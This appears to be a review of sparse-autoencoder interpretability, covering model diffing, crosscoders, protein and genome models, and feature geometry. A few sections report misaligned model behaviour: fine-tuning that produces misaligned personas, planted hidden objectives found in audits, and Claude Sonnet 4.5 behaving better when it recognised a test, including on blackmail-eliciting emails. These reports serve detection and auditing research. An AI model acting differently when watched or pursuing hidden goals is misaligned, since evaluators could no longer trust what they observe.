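They propose that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training data. On this account, a character who gives bad advice makes the fine-tuning answers more likely, so training strengthens that character, including its other traits. Consistent with this, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the models trained on obviously wrong advice.

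This result improves our understanding of the models, because few people would have guessed that bad health advice strengthens features for sarcasm. It is less clear that researchers needed an SAE to find the role of a persona. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a different model, o3-mini, for insecure code, its written reasoning, which can be read without an SAE, sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cites work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in their activations. Such a direction shows that the models have something in common, while the SAE divides the change into parts that researchers can describe from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues say SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but this is their impression, not a measured comparison.

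The strongest case that sparse autoencoders have an advantage over behavioural testing comes from fine-tuning on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score on the 44 test questions was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

The comparison leaves out other methods that take little compute, though. Wang and colleagues had already chosen the feature because it tracked misalignment in other models, and a probe or an average difference in activations from those models might have given the same warning. The rise at 5% also doesn't mean that the model would ever behave badly, since it may accurately measure a shift too small to matter.

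A useful warning system has to find problems nobody has defined yet. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading those features' descriptions might have noticed them without the misalignment questions. But the steering test that separated causes from side effects still depended on questions that elicited a known behaviour. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge made the audit relatively easy.

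Fine-tuning on a subject also strengthens features that have nothing to do with misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) trains a second model on good data from the same subject and subtracts its feature changes from those of the first model, so that features specific to the bad data rank above features of the subject. For example, if a car-repair feature rises by 0.5 after training on either bad or good car advice, and a toxic-character feature rises by 0.3 after the bad advice only, the subtraction leaves 0 for car repair and 0.3 for toxic characters.

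OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes features associated with helpful assistants that became less active after training on bad advice. Intervening on these features showed that they contribute to good behaviour, so a search only for features that become more active would miss part of the mechanism.

Researchers can also compare two models without an SAE. In a study cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than prompting did. Language models can also compare the two models' outputs, as in the comparisons of Grok-4 with other chatbots. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved a method of this kind in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, and found that it performed about as well as an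 SAE-based method but tended to describe differences more abstractly. A language model is therefore a reasonable first choice for finding changes in behaviour, while SAE features have the advantage that researchers can steer with them to look for a cause.

### From bad answers back to features

Ranking features by their change in activity requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) address both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* by comparing good and bad answers from a single model. Their first case was a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They gave it prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes to acceptable ones, and collected 35 pairs of answers, each pair from the same prompt.

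For each feature, they estimated how much its direction had contributed to each answer. Let a be the activation on a token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the feature's decoder direction. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. The estimated contribution is

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

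Suppose the activation is 2 units above average along d, and each unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Then δ is 0.4, meaning that returning the direction to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4 and make the bad answer less likely. If each unit lowers the loss on the good answer by only 0.05, δ for that answer is 0.1. The difference of 0.3 suggests that the direction made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate, so it can be far off when the change in the activation is large, but it lets the researchers score all 2 million features without running the model separately for each one.

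They averaged these differences over tokens and pairs, took the top 100 features, and tested them by steering. This set contained more features that changed the behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activity did, and the average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, where a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The top feature was the same for both behaviours, endorsing someone's beliefs and giving malicious advice. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it makes a model aggressive and inflammatory. It was also the strongest feature for steering toward either behaviour. The two behaviours don't seem closely related, so researchers would have been unlikely to look for a feature they share.

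The experiment compares two ways of choosing SAE features but doesn't compare SAEs with other methods. The formula doesn't use the encoder and would work with directions from any source. One could subtract the average activation for good answers from the average for bad ones in each case, then check whether the two directions are similar. That might reveal the connection without a dictionary, although someone would still have to work out what the shared direction represents.

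### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the original model may have no feature for something the model learned later. Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 partly to deal with this. The version for comparing models reads the activations of both at once and gives each feature a single value but two decoder directions. If x is the activation of the base model and y that of the chat model, the reconstructions are

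x̂ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₘpₘ + b

ŷ = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₘqₘ + c

A feature that only the chat model needs should have a base direction p of length zero. Researchers measure this with

Δ = ½[1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖q‖, ‖p‖)]

which is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction is zero. Early crosscoders had a distinct group of features with Δ close to 1, which looked like concepts that chat training had added.

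Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these features exist in both models. The L1 penalty, which is λf(‖p‖ + ‖q‖) for each feature, produces false differences in two ways.

The first is an extreme form of the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in ordinary SAEs. Suppose a feature has the value 1 when active, and its concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat activation and one of length 0.5 to the base activation. A base direction of length s adds (0.5 − s)² + λs to the loss. With λ = 1.2, this is smallest at s = 0, while the chat direction keeps a length of 1.4. Δ is then 1, although the base model represents the concept at a quarter of its strength in the chat model.

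The second occurs even when both models represent a concept equally strongly. A shared feature with the value 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Replacing it with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature gives a total penalty of λ(0 + 1) + λ(1 + 0), which is also 2λ. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder can split one concept into two features that each seem unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

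They detect both faults using the activations. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiples of its chat direction that best fit the base activations and the chat activations, then divide the first by the second. In the shrinkage example, the result is 0.25 rather than 0. To tell the two faults apart, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. A concept lost to shrinkage appears in the error for the base model, while a split concept appears in the reconstruction because another feature represents it.

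They address this by training the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no length penalty to shrink the weaker direction. BatchTopK also limits the number of active features, so splitting a concept wastes one of them. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

Minder and colleagues then checked whether the features account for the difference in behaviour. They added the contributions of chosen features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own predictions this closed. Over the first nine tokens tested in each answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a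 high Δ did not predict a feature's effect.

The chat-specific features included one for questions about the model's own feelings, one for false statements by the user, and several for different reasons to refuse a request. One of the refusal features responds to prejudice against a nationality but not to a question about building a bomb. These distinctions would be hard to see from a single refusal direction.

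Conversations given to chat models contain special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, and 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's activations on these tokens alone and kept the base model's everywhere else. This captured at least as much of the overall difference between the two models as using the best half of the features. The method is much simpler and shows where much of chat behaviour is located, but it doesn't identify the concepts involved.

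Over whole answers, the crosscoder's error contained at least as much information about the difference between the models as its features did. The results also come from the middle layers of small models. A crosscoder can't show whether chat training created a feature or only made an existing one fire in new situations.

### Comparing a model with a panel

A crosscoder needs retraining for every new pair of models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on a panel of four models and reuse it for each new one. The panel models read the same text as the new model, and their activations determine the feature values z. For the new model, the researchers fit only a decoder D, then train a second SAE on whatever the first dictionary fails to explain:

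r = h − Dz

Here h is the new model's activation and r is the remainder. Features learned from r should describe how the new model differs from the panel.

To test this, Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen models three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse or defending Ptolemy's account of planetary motion. They ranked features by the difference in activation between answers that expressed the objective and ordinary answers. The feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked twelfth with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a crosscoder. Suppressing six of the leading directions completely removed the planted behaviour in both models without causing it to appear in the ordinary answers.

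The method therefore shortens the list an auditor has to read. It hasn't been shown to find anything a simpler method would miss, because the answers used for the ranking already included the dessert's name or praise for the epicycles. Counting unusual words, or asking a language model to compare the two sets of answers, would probably have revealed the objectives too. A harder test would use an objective that is less obvious in the text.

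The first dictionary left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% of the variation in Qwen's. Even for models in the panel, it left between 31% and 53% unexplained. The remainder must therefore include ordinary information that the dictionary reconstructs badly, as well as unusual behaviour, so a feature's presence there is weak evidence that it is unique to the new model.

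Wu and Che also examined Qwen2.5 without planting anything. They found a group of features about emergency powers, media suspension during unrest, and public order taking priority over individual rights. The model refused every prompt in one political set, and in another it always framed social issues in terms of law and order. Suppressing the features reduced these rates from 100% to 64% and 42%, with almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. The intervention connects the features to the behaviour, but reading a few answers would have revealed the behaviour too, since it appeared in all of them. Wu and Che add that the result depends on which models are in the panel. If their backgrounds were more similar, the same framing might look normal, and a fault shared by all of them would not stand out.

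### Checks before release

Developers have begun to use these comparisons on new commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. It compares the model's internal representations at different points in training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during training, and that they were also active on a set of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

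When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model said less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognizing that it was being tested, which matters for the decision to release it. An evaluator who read only the model's answers could have suspected this but not confirmed it.

The model's test awareness was plain from what it wrote and was not discovered through the features. Fortune (2025) reported that the model told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The internal methods added a way to change this awareness and observe the effect. More realistic test scenarios could address the same question without access to activations, although it is hard to know whether a scenario is realistic enough to fool the model.

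Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview extends this work to large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, features for "transgressive action", and test awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Internal methods have their clearest advantage in detecting this unspoken awareness, because even a careful reader can't find it in the transcripts. But a probe trained on examples of test-like and ordinary prompts would share that advantage.

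## Discovery in protein and genome language models

People can tell whether a feature responds to surprise by reading a list of headlines, but they can't read protein sequences that way. A protein is a chain of amino acids, most of which belong to 20 types. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of these chains, and genome language models learn from DNA in a similar way. An SAE works on these models as it does on text models, with an amino acid or a DNA letter as the token.

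Protein and genome language models are a demanding test of discovery because a feature may track something that no biologist has named. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, one curated database of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025, and programs trained on such lists are biased toward patterns already listed. Training an SAE requires no such list, and researchers can then check its features against databases that biologists compiled without reference to the model, and in principle by experiment. However, a feature without a match could reflect unknown biology, a quirk of the training data or a fault in the SAE.

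### Matching features to database labels

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on a small version of the protein language model ESM-2, which has six layers and 320-dimensional activations. They compared the features with 433 labels from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the parts of proteins and their functions, such as metal-binding sites.

A label can cover hundreds of amino acids while a matching feature fires on only a few. For example, one feature fires on two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain. On the 45 examples in the test set, it had perfect precision but covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, for an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere inside it, which raises this feature's recall and F1 score to 1.

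With over 4 million possible pairs of a feature and a label, some could match by chance. A pair therefore counted as a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on 25,000 others. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched at least one label, compared with up to 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 different labels, and the neurons up to 15.

The raw counts in the first comparison overstate the difference, because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. About 25% of the features match a label, compared with 14% of the neurons. The number of labels matched is more informative, though a larger set of candidates also has more chances to match. Simon and Zou see the gap as strong evidence of superposition. It does show that most of these concepts don't line up with single neurons, but 143 directions could fit at right angles in 320 dimensions without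 any superposition. A linear probe can also find directions that don't line up with neurons, and the comparison didn't include one.

A control experiment tested whether the matches between SAE features and biological labels came from what ESM-2 had learned. New SAEs trained on activations from ESM-2 with shuffled weights had hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for the more complex labels.

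Fewer than 20% of features across the layers matched any label. Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to automatically interpret a random sample of 1,200 features, and the median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72. They also gave Claude each protein's database information, so the correlation shows that many features follow properties biologists have already recorded in some form. For example, one unlabelled feature fires on a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that has a name but no label in Swiss-Prot.

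Researchers have tested whether ESM-2 uses some of its features. Three of them fire on every third amino acid in stretches like those in collagen, where glycine repeats at that interval. Increasing the activation of these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. An intervention like this can confirm what the model does with a pattern, but it can't show that the pattern matters in living cells, though biologists already knew that it does for collagen.

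### Predicting heat stability and location in the cell

A feature that doesn't match a label can also be useful if it predicts a property biologists care about. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained TopK SAEs on a larger version of ESM-2 and fitted linear probes to the feature values. The probes predicted four properties, including a protein's melting temperature and its location in the cell. The researchers then examined the features with the largest probe weights.

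The SAE probes did about as well as linear probes on the original activations. In most layers they did better at predicting secondary structure, the local folding of the chain into helices and strands. SAE probes did better here than in the large comparison on text, but their main purpose was to provide weights that a biologist could interpret.

The heat stability data were the melting temperatures of 48,000 proteins from 13 species. In the middle layers, the features with the largest weights mostly detect single amino acids. One detects glutamine, and biologists already knew that proteins with little glutamine tend to withstand heat better. A feature in an earlier layer detects water-repelling amino acids in the protein's core, which help to hold it together. Much of the prediction therefore depends on which amino acids a protein contains, a useful finding about the model rather than about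 proteins. Adams and colleagues think this dependence explains why larger models have been no better at this task.

The features that best predict that a protein belongs in the cell nucleus fire on nuclear localization signals, short patterns that direct a protein there. One feature fires on a two-part signal even when the distance between the parts varies. Adams and colleagues argue that their probe would have provided a strong hypothesis if nobody had known about these signals. That is plausible, but they could recognize the right features because they knew the signals, and they chose which layers to discuss partly by how interpretable the features were.

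One feature that predicts whether a protein is located in the membrane fires mainly on runs of the amino acid alanine, and Adams and colleagues don't know why. They suggest the cause could be biased training data, a limitation of the SAE or of ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. Another feature, which detects a binding site for ATP, the molecule that cells use for energy, was the best predictor of which human proteins hamster cells would fail to produce. Adams and colleagues propose that these proteins disrupt the cell's metabolism. They leave experiments on unexplained features for future work.

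*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports a similar result for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with high melting temperatures fired both on amino acids known to stabilize nanobodies and on uncharacterized candidates.

### Genes and exons in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on its layer 26 activations. They then took stretches of DNA with a known property and looked for features that fired more there than elsewhere. Because this search starts from a known concept, any match is a rediscovery of that concept.

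A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a genome language model has features for genes, for parts of proteins that fold into helices, and for the boundaries of exons, the sections of a gene that remain after the cell cuts out the rest. A second SAE, trained only on data from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), has a feature that fires after mutations that shift how the rest of a gene is read or end it too early, and responds less to milder mutations. The exon features identified in human DNA also marked genes in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. This shows that the features apply beyond one species, though both are mammals with similar gene structure.

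### Missing entries in databases

When a feature matches a label almost everywhere, the exceptions may be errors in the database. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. They found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database. They found a missing label for a domain called peptidase S1 in the same way.

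InterPro confirms that each pattern occurs somewhere in the protein, but not that it occurs exactly where the feature fires. The information also already existed but was not in Swiss-Prot. A third feature fires next to the places where a bacterial enzyme binds a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou used the labelled sites in one protein to suggest sites in related proteins where none were labelled. No database had confirmed the suggested sites, and Simon and Zou say they need further validation. These three examples don't establish how often an apparent false alarm is a missing label.

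Brixi and colleagues make a similar proposal for prophages, which are virus genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. One feature activates on known prophages in *E. coli* and on regions that geNomad, a detection program, had not marked. These regions contained genes associated with prophages, such as those for integrases, which are enzymes that insert DNA into a genome. This evidence is only suggestive, since other mobile pieces of DNA also carry integrase genes.

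The feature also fires on CRISPR spacers, which are fragments of foreign DNA, often from viruses, that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It still fired after the researchers scrambled the spacers, so they conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorized viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer is no longer viral DNA, so the feature is probably responding to the surrounding CRISPR pattern, which could mislead anyone using it to find prophages.

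In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. After filtering, the single feature scored 0.636 and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. The feature's score is good for one feature from an SAE trained without labels, but geNomad scored about 0.79. The feature was also unreliable. In some genomes it fired cleanly on prophages, but in others it was noisy or fired mostly outside them.

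In the same benchmark, scans with a range of genome models flagged 305 regions that were not on the verified list. On manual review, 22 were likely prophages and 92 were possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak signal, looked like another kind of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. The list therefore misses some real prophages, but a detection outside it is unreliable without further evidence.

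The 2026 version of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports laboratory experiments on DNA that the model generated. These experiments test the model's ability to design sequences, not whether the prophage feature correctly classifies a particular region.

### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The best example of a new claim that researchers tested on independent data comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026). The paper concerns Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Blood contains fragments of DNA from dead cells, and Prima Mente used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The classifier's training data came from 81 people in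 an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Using probes, they could easily read both methylation and fragment length from the activations of single fragments, but this didn't show which one the classifier used. They therefore trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's influence on the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

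They then tested the idea without the SAE or Pleiades:

1. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate predictors.
2. They repeated the selection of predictors on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 that they had selected at least 90 times.
3. They fitted a logistic regression to these 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate study, called OPTIMA.

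For comparison, they applied the same procedure to methylation measurements and to estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result supports the claim that fragment length carries some information about Alzheimer's disease in these two groups, since the interval for length lies above 0.5. It doesn't show that length predicts the disease better than methylation, because 25 people are too few and the intervals overlap widely. The test also checked only the general idea that length matters, not the nine SAE features.

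Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be related to Alzheimer's or to another difference between patients and controls, such as how the samples were collected. The patients and controls in the training group were similar in age and sex, and the researchers ranked the measurements within each person to reduce batch differences. Any effect of the disease on fragment length, and the mechanism behind it, remain hypothetical. Some of the selected regions lie near genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's, but the researchers haven't shown that the regions control those genes.

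The classifier did no better than chance on a set of Parkinson's patients and controls, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire suggests the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also have failed because the Parkinson's samples differed in some technical way. To tell which, researchers would need blood samples from Alzheimer's patients and Parkinson's patients that had gone through the same procedure.

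Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained for general use. The study calls the work an early proof of concept and says that validation in larger groups is under way. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, but its systematic use for Alzheimer's was new. A researcher who had thought of trying it could have run the same regression without an SAE. The SAE provided a reason to try it before many other candidates. The study doesn't test whether a simpler method would have provided the same reason, such as removing the direction found by the length probe and measuring how much worse the classifier became.

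## How feature directions are arranged

A biologist or an auditor usually examines features one at a time, but researchers can also study a whole dictionary. Every decoder direction has length one, so it is a point on a sphere in activation space, and a dictionary of 16,000 features is a cloud of 16,000 points. If features with related meanings lie close together, the shape of the cloud may show how the model organizes its concepts.

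Closeness here means the cosine of the angle between two directions, which equals their dot product because both have length one. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near 0, so a value of 0.5 is unusual. Researchers can also measure co-activation, which is how often two features fire on the same text. The angles come from the decoder, but the encoder determines which features fire, so neither measure can be calculated from the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a decoder direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present.

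Clusters are harder to define. One can group directions by angle or, as in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by whether they share a low-dimensional subspace. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the number of directions in each cluster with the number of dimensions needed for 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio is 2.18 for an SAE on GPT-2 and 1.67 for one on Mistral-7B, which the paper takes as a sign that several features share one structure. However, the 80% cut-off itself raises the ratio, so even directions at equal angles to one another, with no further structure, would give between 1.25 and 1.5. Clusters can also miss related features, because an SAE often spreads a curved concept over many local features, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports.

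### Parallelograms and word length

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) examines the dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B at three scales: relations between a few features, large groups of features, and the shape of the whole cloud of features.

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms. If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", the four words form a parallelogram. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, the words form a trapezoid. Li and colleagues computed the difference between every pair of decoder directions and grouped similar differences together. A model with a single direction for "capital of" should produce a group containing Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern, but they found mostly noise.

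A small example shows how an irrelevant property can hide a parallelogram. Give each word three coordinates, for female, royal and number of letters:

man = (0, 0, 3), woman = (1, 0, 5), king = (0, 1, 4), queen = (1, 1, 5)

The step from "man" to "woman" is (1, 0, 2), and the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0, 1). The steps differ only in the last coordinate, word length, because "woman" is two letters longer than "man" and "queen" is one letter longer than "king". Without that coordinate, both steps are (1, 0).

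Something similar happens in Gemma. Many SAE features in early layers correspond to single tokens, so Li and colleagues instead studied the model's layer 0 activations for word pairs with known relations. The differences between the two words' activations varied most along a direction that mainly tracked word length. They removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which keeps directions that separate relations and drops those that vary within a relation. The parallelograms and trapezoids then became much clearer.

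LDA needs labels showing which pairs share a relation, and it finds directions that make those pairs look alike. Some improvement on those pairs is therefore guaranteed, and new pairs would be a better test. The clearer shapes appeared in the activations, so they are weaker evidence about the SAE's decoder directions, where the original search failed.

### Features that fire together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire on the same texts also have similar directions. They used a layer 12 SAE with about 16,000 features and ran 50,000 documents through the model. Two features counted as firing together if both were active in the same block of 256 tokens, so the measure reflects a shared subject or style more than a shared word.

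Common features often fire together by chance. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁n₀m₁m₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks where both features fire, n₀₀ the number where neither does, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers where only one does. The first feature fires in n₁ blocks and does not fire in n₀, and m₁ and m₀ are the same counts for the second. If each feature fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks, we would expect both to fire in 10 blocks by chance, and an overlap of 10 gives a φ of 0. If both fire in 55 blocks, φ is 0.5.

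Li and colleagues sorted the features into groups using only these scores, not the features' directions. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. The researchers call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

To test whether the lobes also occupy different regions of the cloud, they grouped the features a second time using only the angles between decoder directions. The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did when the labels of the angle-based groups were shuffled. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. On features held out from training, it scored 74 standard deviations higher than it did when random directions replaced the decoder directions.

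These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the link is, because with thousands of features even a weak link would be many standard deviations from chance. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, since they contain no information about the model or the text. A further measurement supports a link for individual features, as pairs with similar directions had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, and the difference was larger in layer 12 than in layer 0.

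Li and colleagues drew the lobes on a flat map, as other researchers have done with whole dictionaries. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts some distances. A map can also be based on descriptions of the features rather than their SAE directions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that lets users zoom from broad groups of features to narrow ones. Its map arranges 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2 by the similarity of their text descriptions, which were written by a language model. A user can, for example, find a rare feature for dashes inside a cluster about punctuation. But neighbours on this map may not have similar decoder directions, and a wrong description puts a feature in the wrong place. The paper demonstrates the tool only in a worked example and does not measure whether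 it works better than searching the descriptions.

### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how the cloud of feature directions spreads over its dimensions. They used PCA, which orders the cloud's axes by the variance along each, called an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues fell approximately as a power law, with the kth proportional to k raised to a negative exponent, whereas a cloud with no preferred direction would have roughly equal eigenvalues.

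| Layer | Exponent | First eigenvalue relative to the hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.24 | about 3 times |
| 12 | −0.47 | about 9 times |
| 24 | −0.25 | about 3 times |

The values in the last column follow from the exponents if the power law holds exactly. Li and colleagues fitted the power law to the 100 largest eigenvalues. They suggest that the middle layers compress information into fewer dimensions to represent abstract concepts efficiently, but the measurement doesn't test this.

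The eigenvalues of the model's activations fell off much more slowly. The two sets of eigenvalues need not match, because each feature appears once in the dictionary, while common or strong features contribute more to the activations. But because they differ, the steep decline describes the dictionary and can't simply be read as a property of the activations.

Li and colleagues also estimated clustering by how far the cloud's entropy falls below that of a normal distribution with the same spread. Their result is hard to use because they interpret lower scores in the middle layers as a sign of strong clustering, although a lower score means less clustering by their definition.

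They say they have not explained why any of these structures form. The structures could come from the language model, the text it was trained on, or the loss used to train the SAE, and describing the cloud in more detail can't show which.

### Clusters and circles from correlated words

Using a system where they knew all the features, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that correlations in text are enough to produce both clusters and circles. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. A small autoencoder compressed each chunk's list of zeros and ones to a few hundred numbers and then reconstructed it. This autoencoder is a stand-in for the language model, not an SAE. Like a language model, it stores features in superposition.

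In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, most features were independent, so interference between them was noise that the ReLU had to filter out. Words are correlated, which makes interference useful. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the word's direction in the compressed space, its reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ)

where bᵢ is a learned offset and Iᵢ is the interference, the sum of wᵢ · wⱼ over all other words j that are present. Suppose "Christmas" has ‖w‖² = 0.8 and an offset of −0.2, and its dot product with "December" is 0.2. On its own, "Christmas" is reconstructed as 0.6. With "December" it rises to 0.8, closer to the correct value of 1. When only "December" is present, the value for "Christmas" is 0, so there is no false alarm.

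The trained autoencoder shows the same effect with words about the Beatles. It could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word present, but in 81% of the validation chunks containing the word, the other words in the chunk improved its reconstruction.

This arrangement also works with smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires each direction to have a length of about one, so the squared lengths of 10,000 directions add up to about 10,000. If the autoencoder instead projects correlated words onto 200 shared dimensions, the total is only 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours sharing dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters such as sports and proper names. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

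January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and PCA on the word data alone gives a circle of months. The autoencoder's directions for the months also formed a circle. As the number of dimensions increased, these directions became nearly perpendicular to each other and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement up to a higher number of dimensions. A model with enough dimensions may not need features to share them, so the absence of a circle doesn't show that the text has no cycle.

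Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a related result for word embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. The four seasons illustrate the idea. Give each pair of seasons a score for how much more often they occur together than chance would predict: 0.5 for neighbouring seasons, 0.1 for opposite ones, and 1 for a season with itself. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the scores form the matrix

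| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) returns the same vector times 0.9, so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9. Apart from the average shared by all four seasons, the only other eigenvector is (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.1. The embedding model uses the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9 as its coordinates, which puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), up to a common scale. The seasons therefore lie on a circle in the right order, without a circle being assumed in the calculation.

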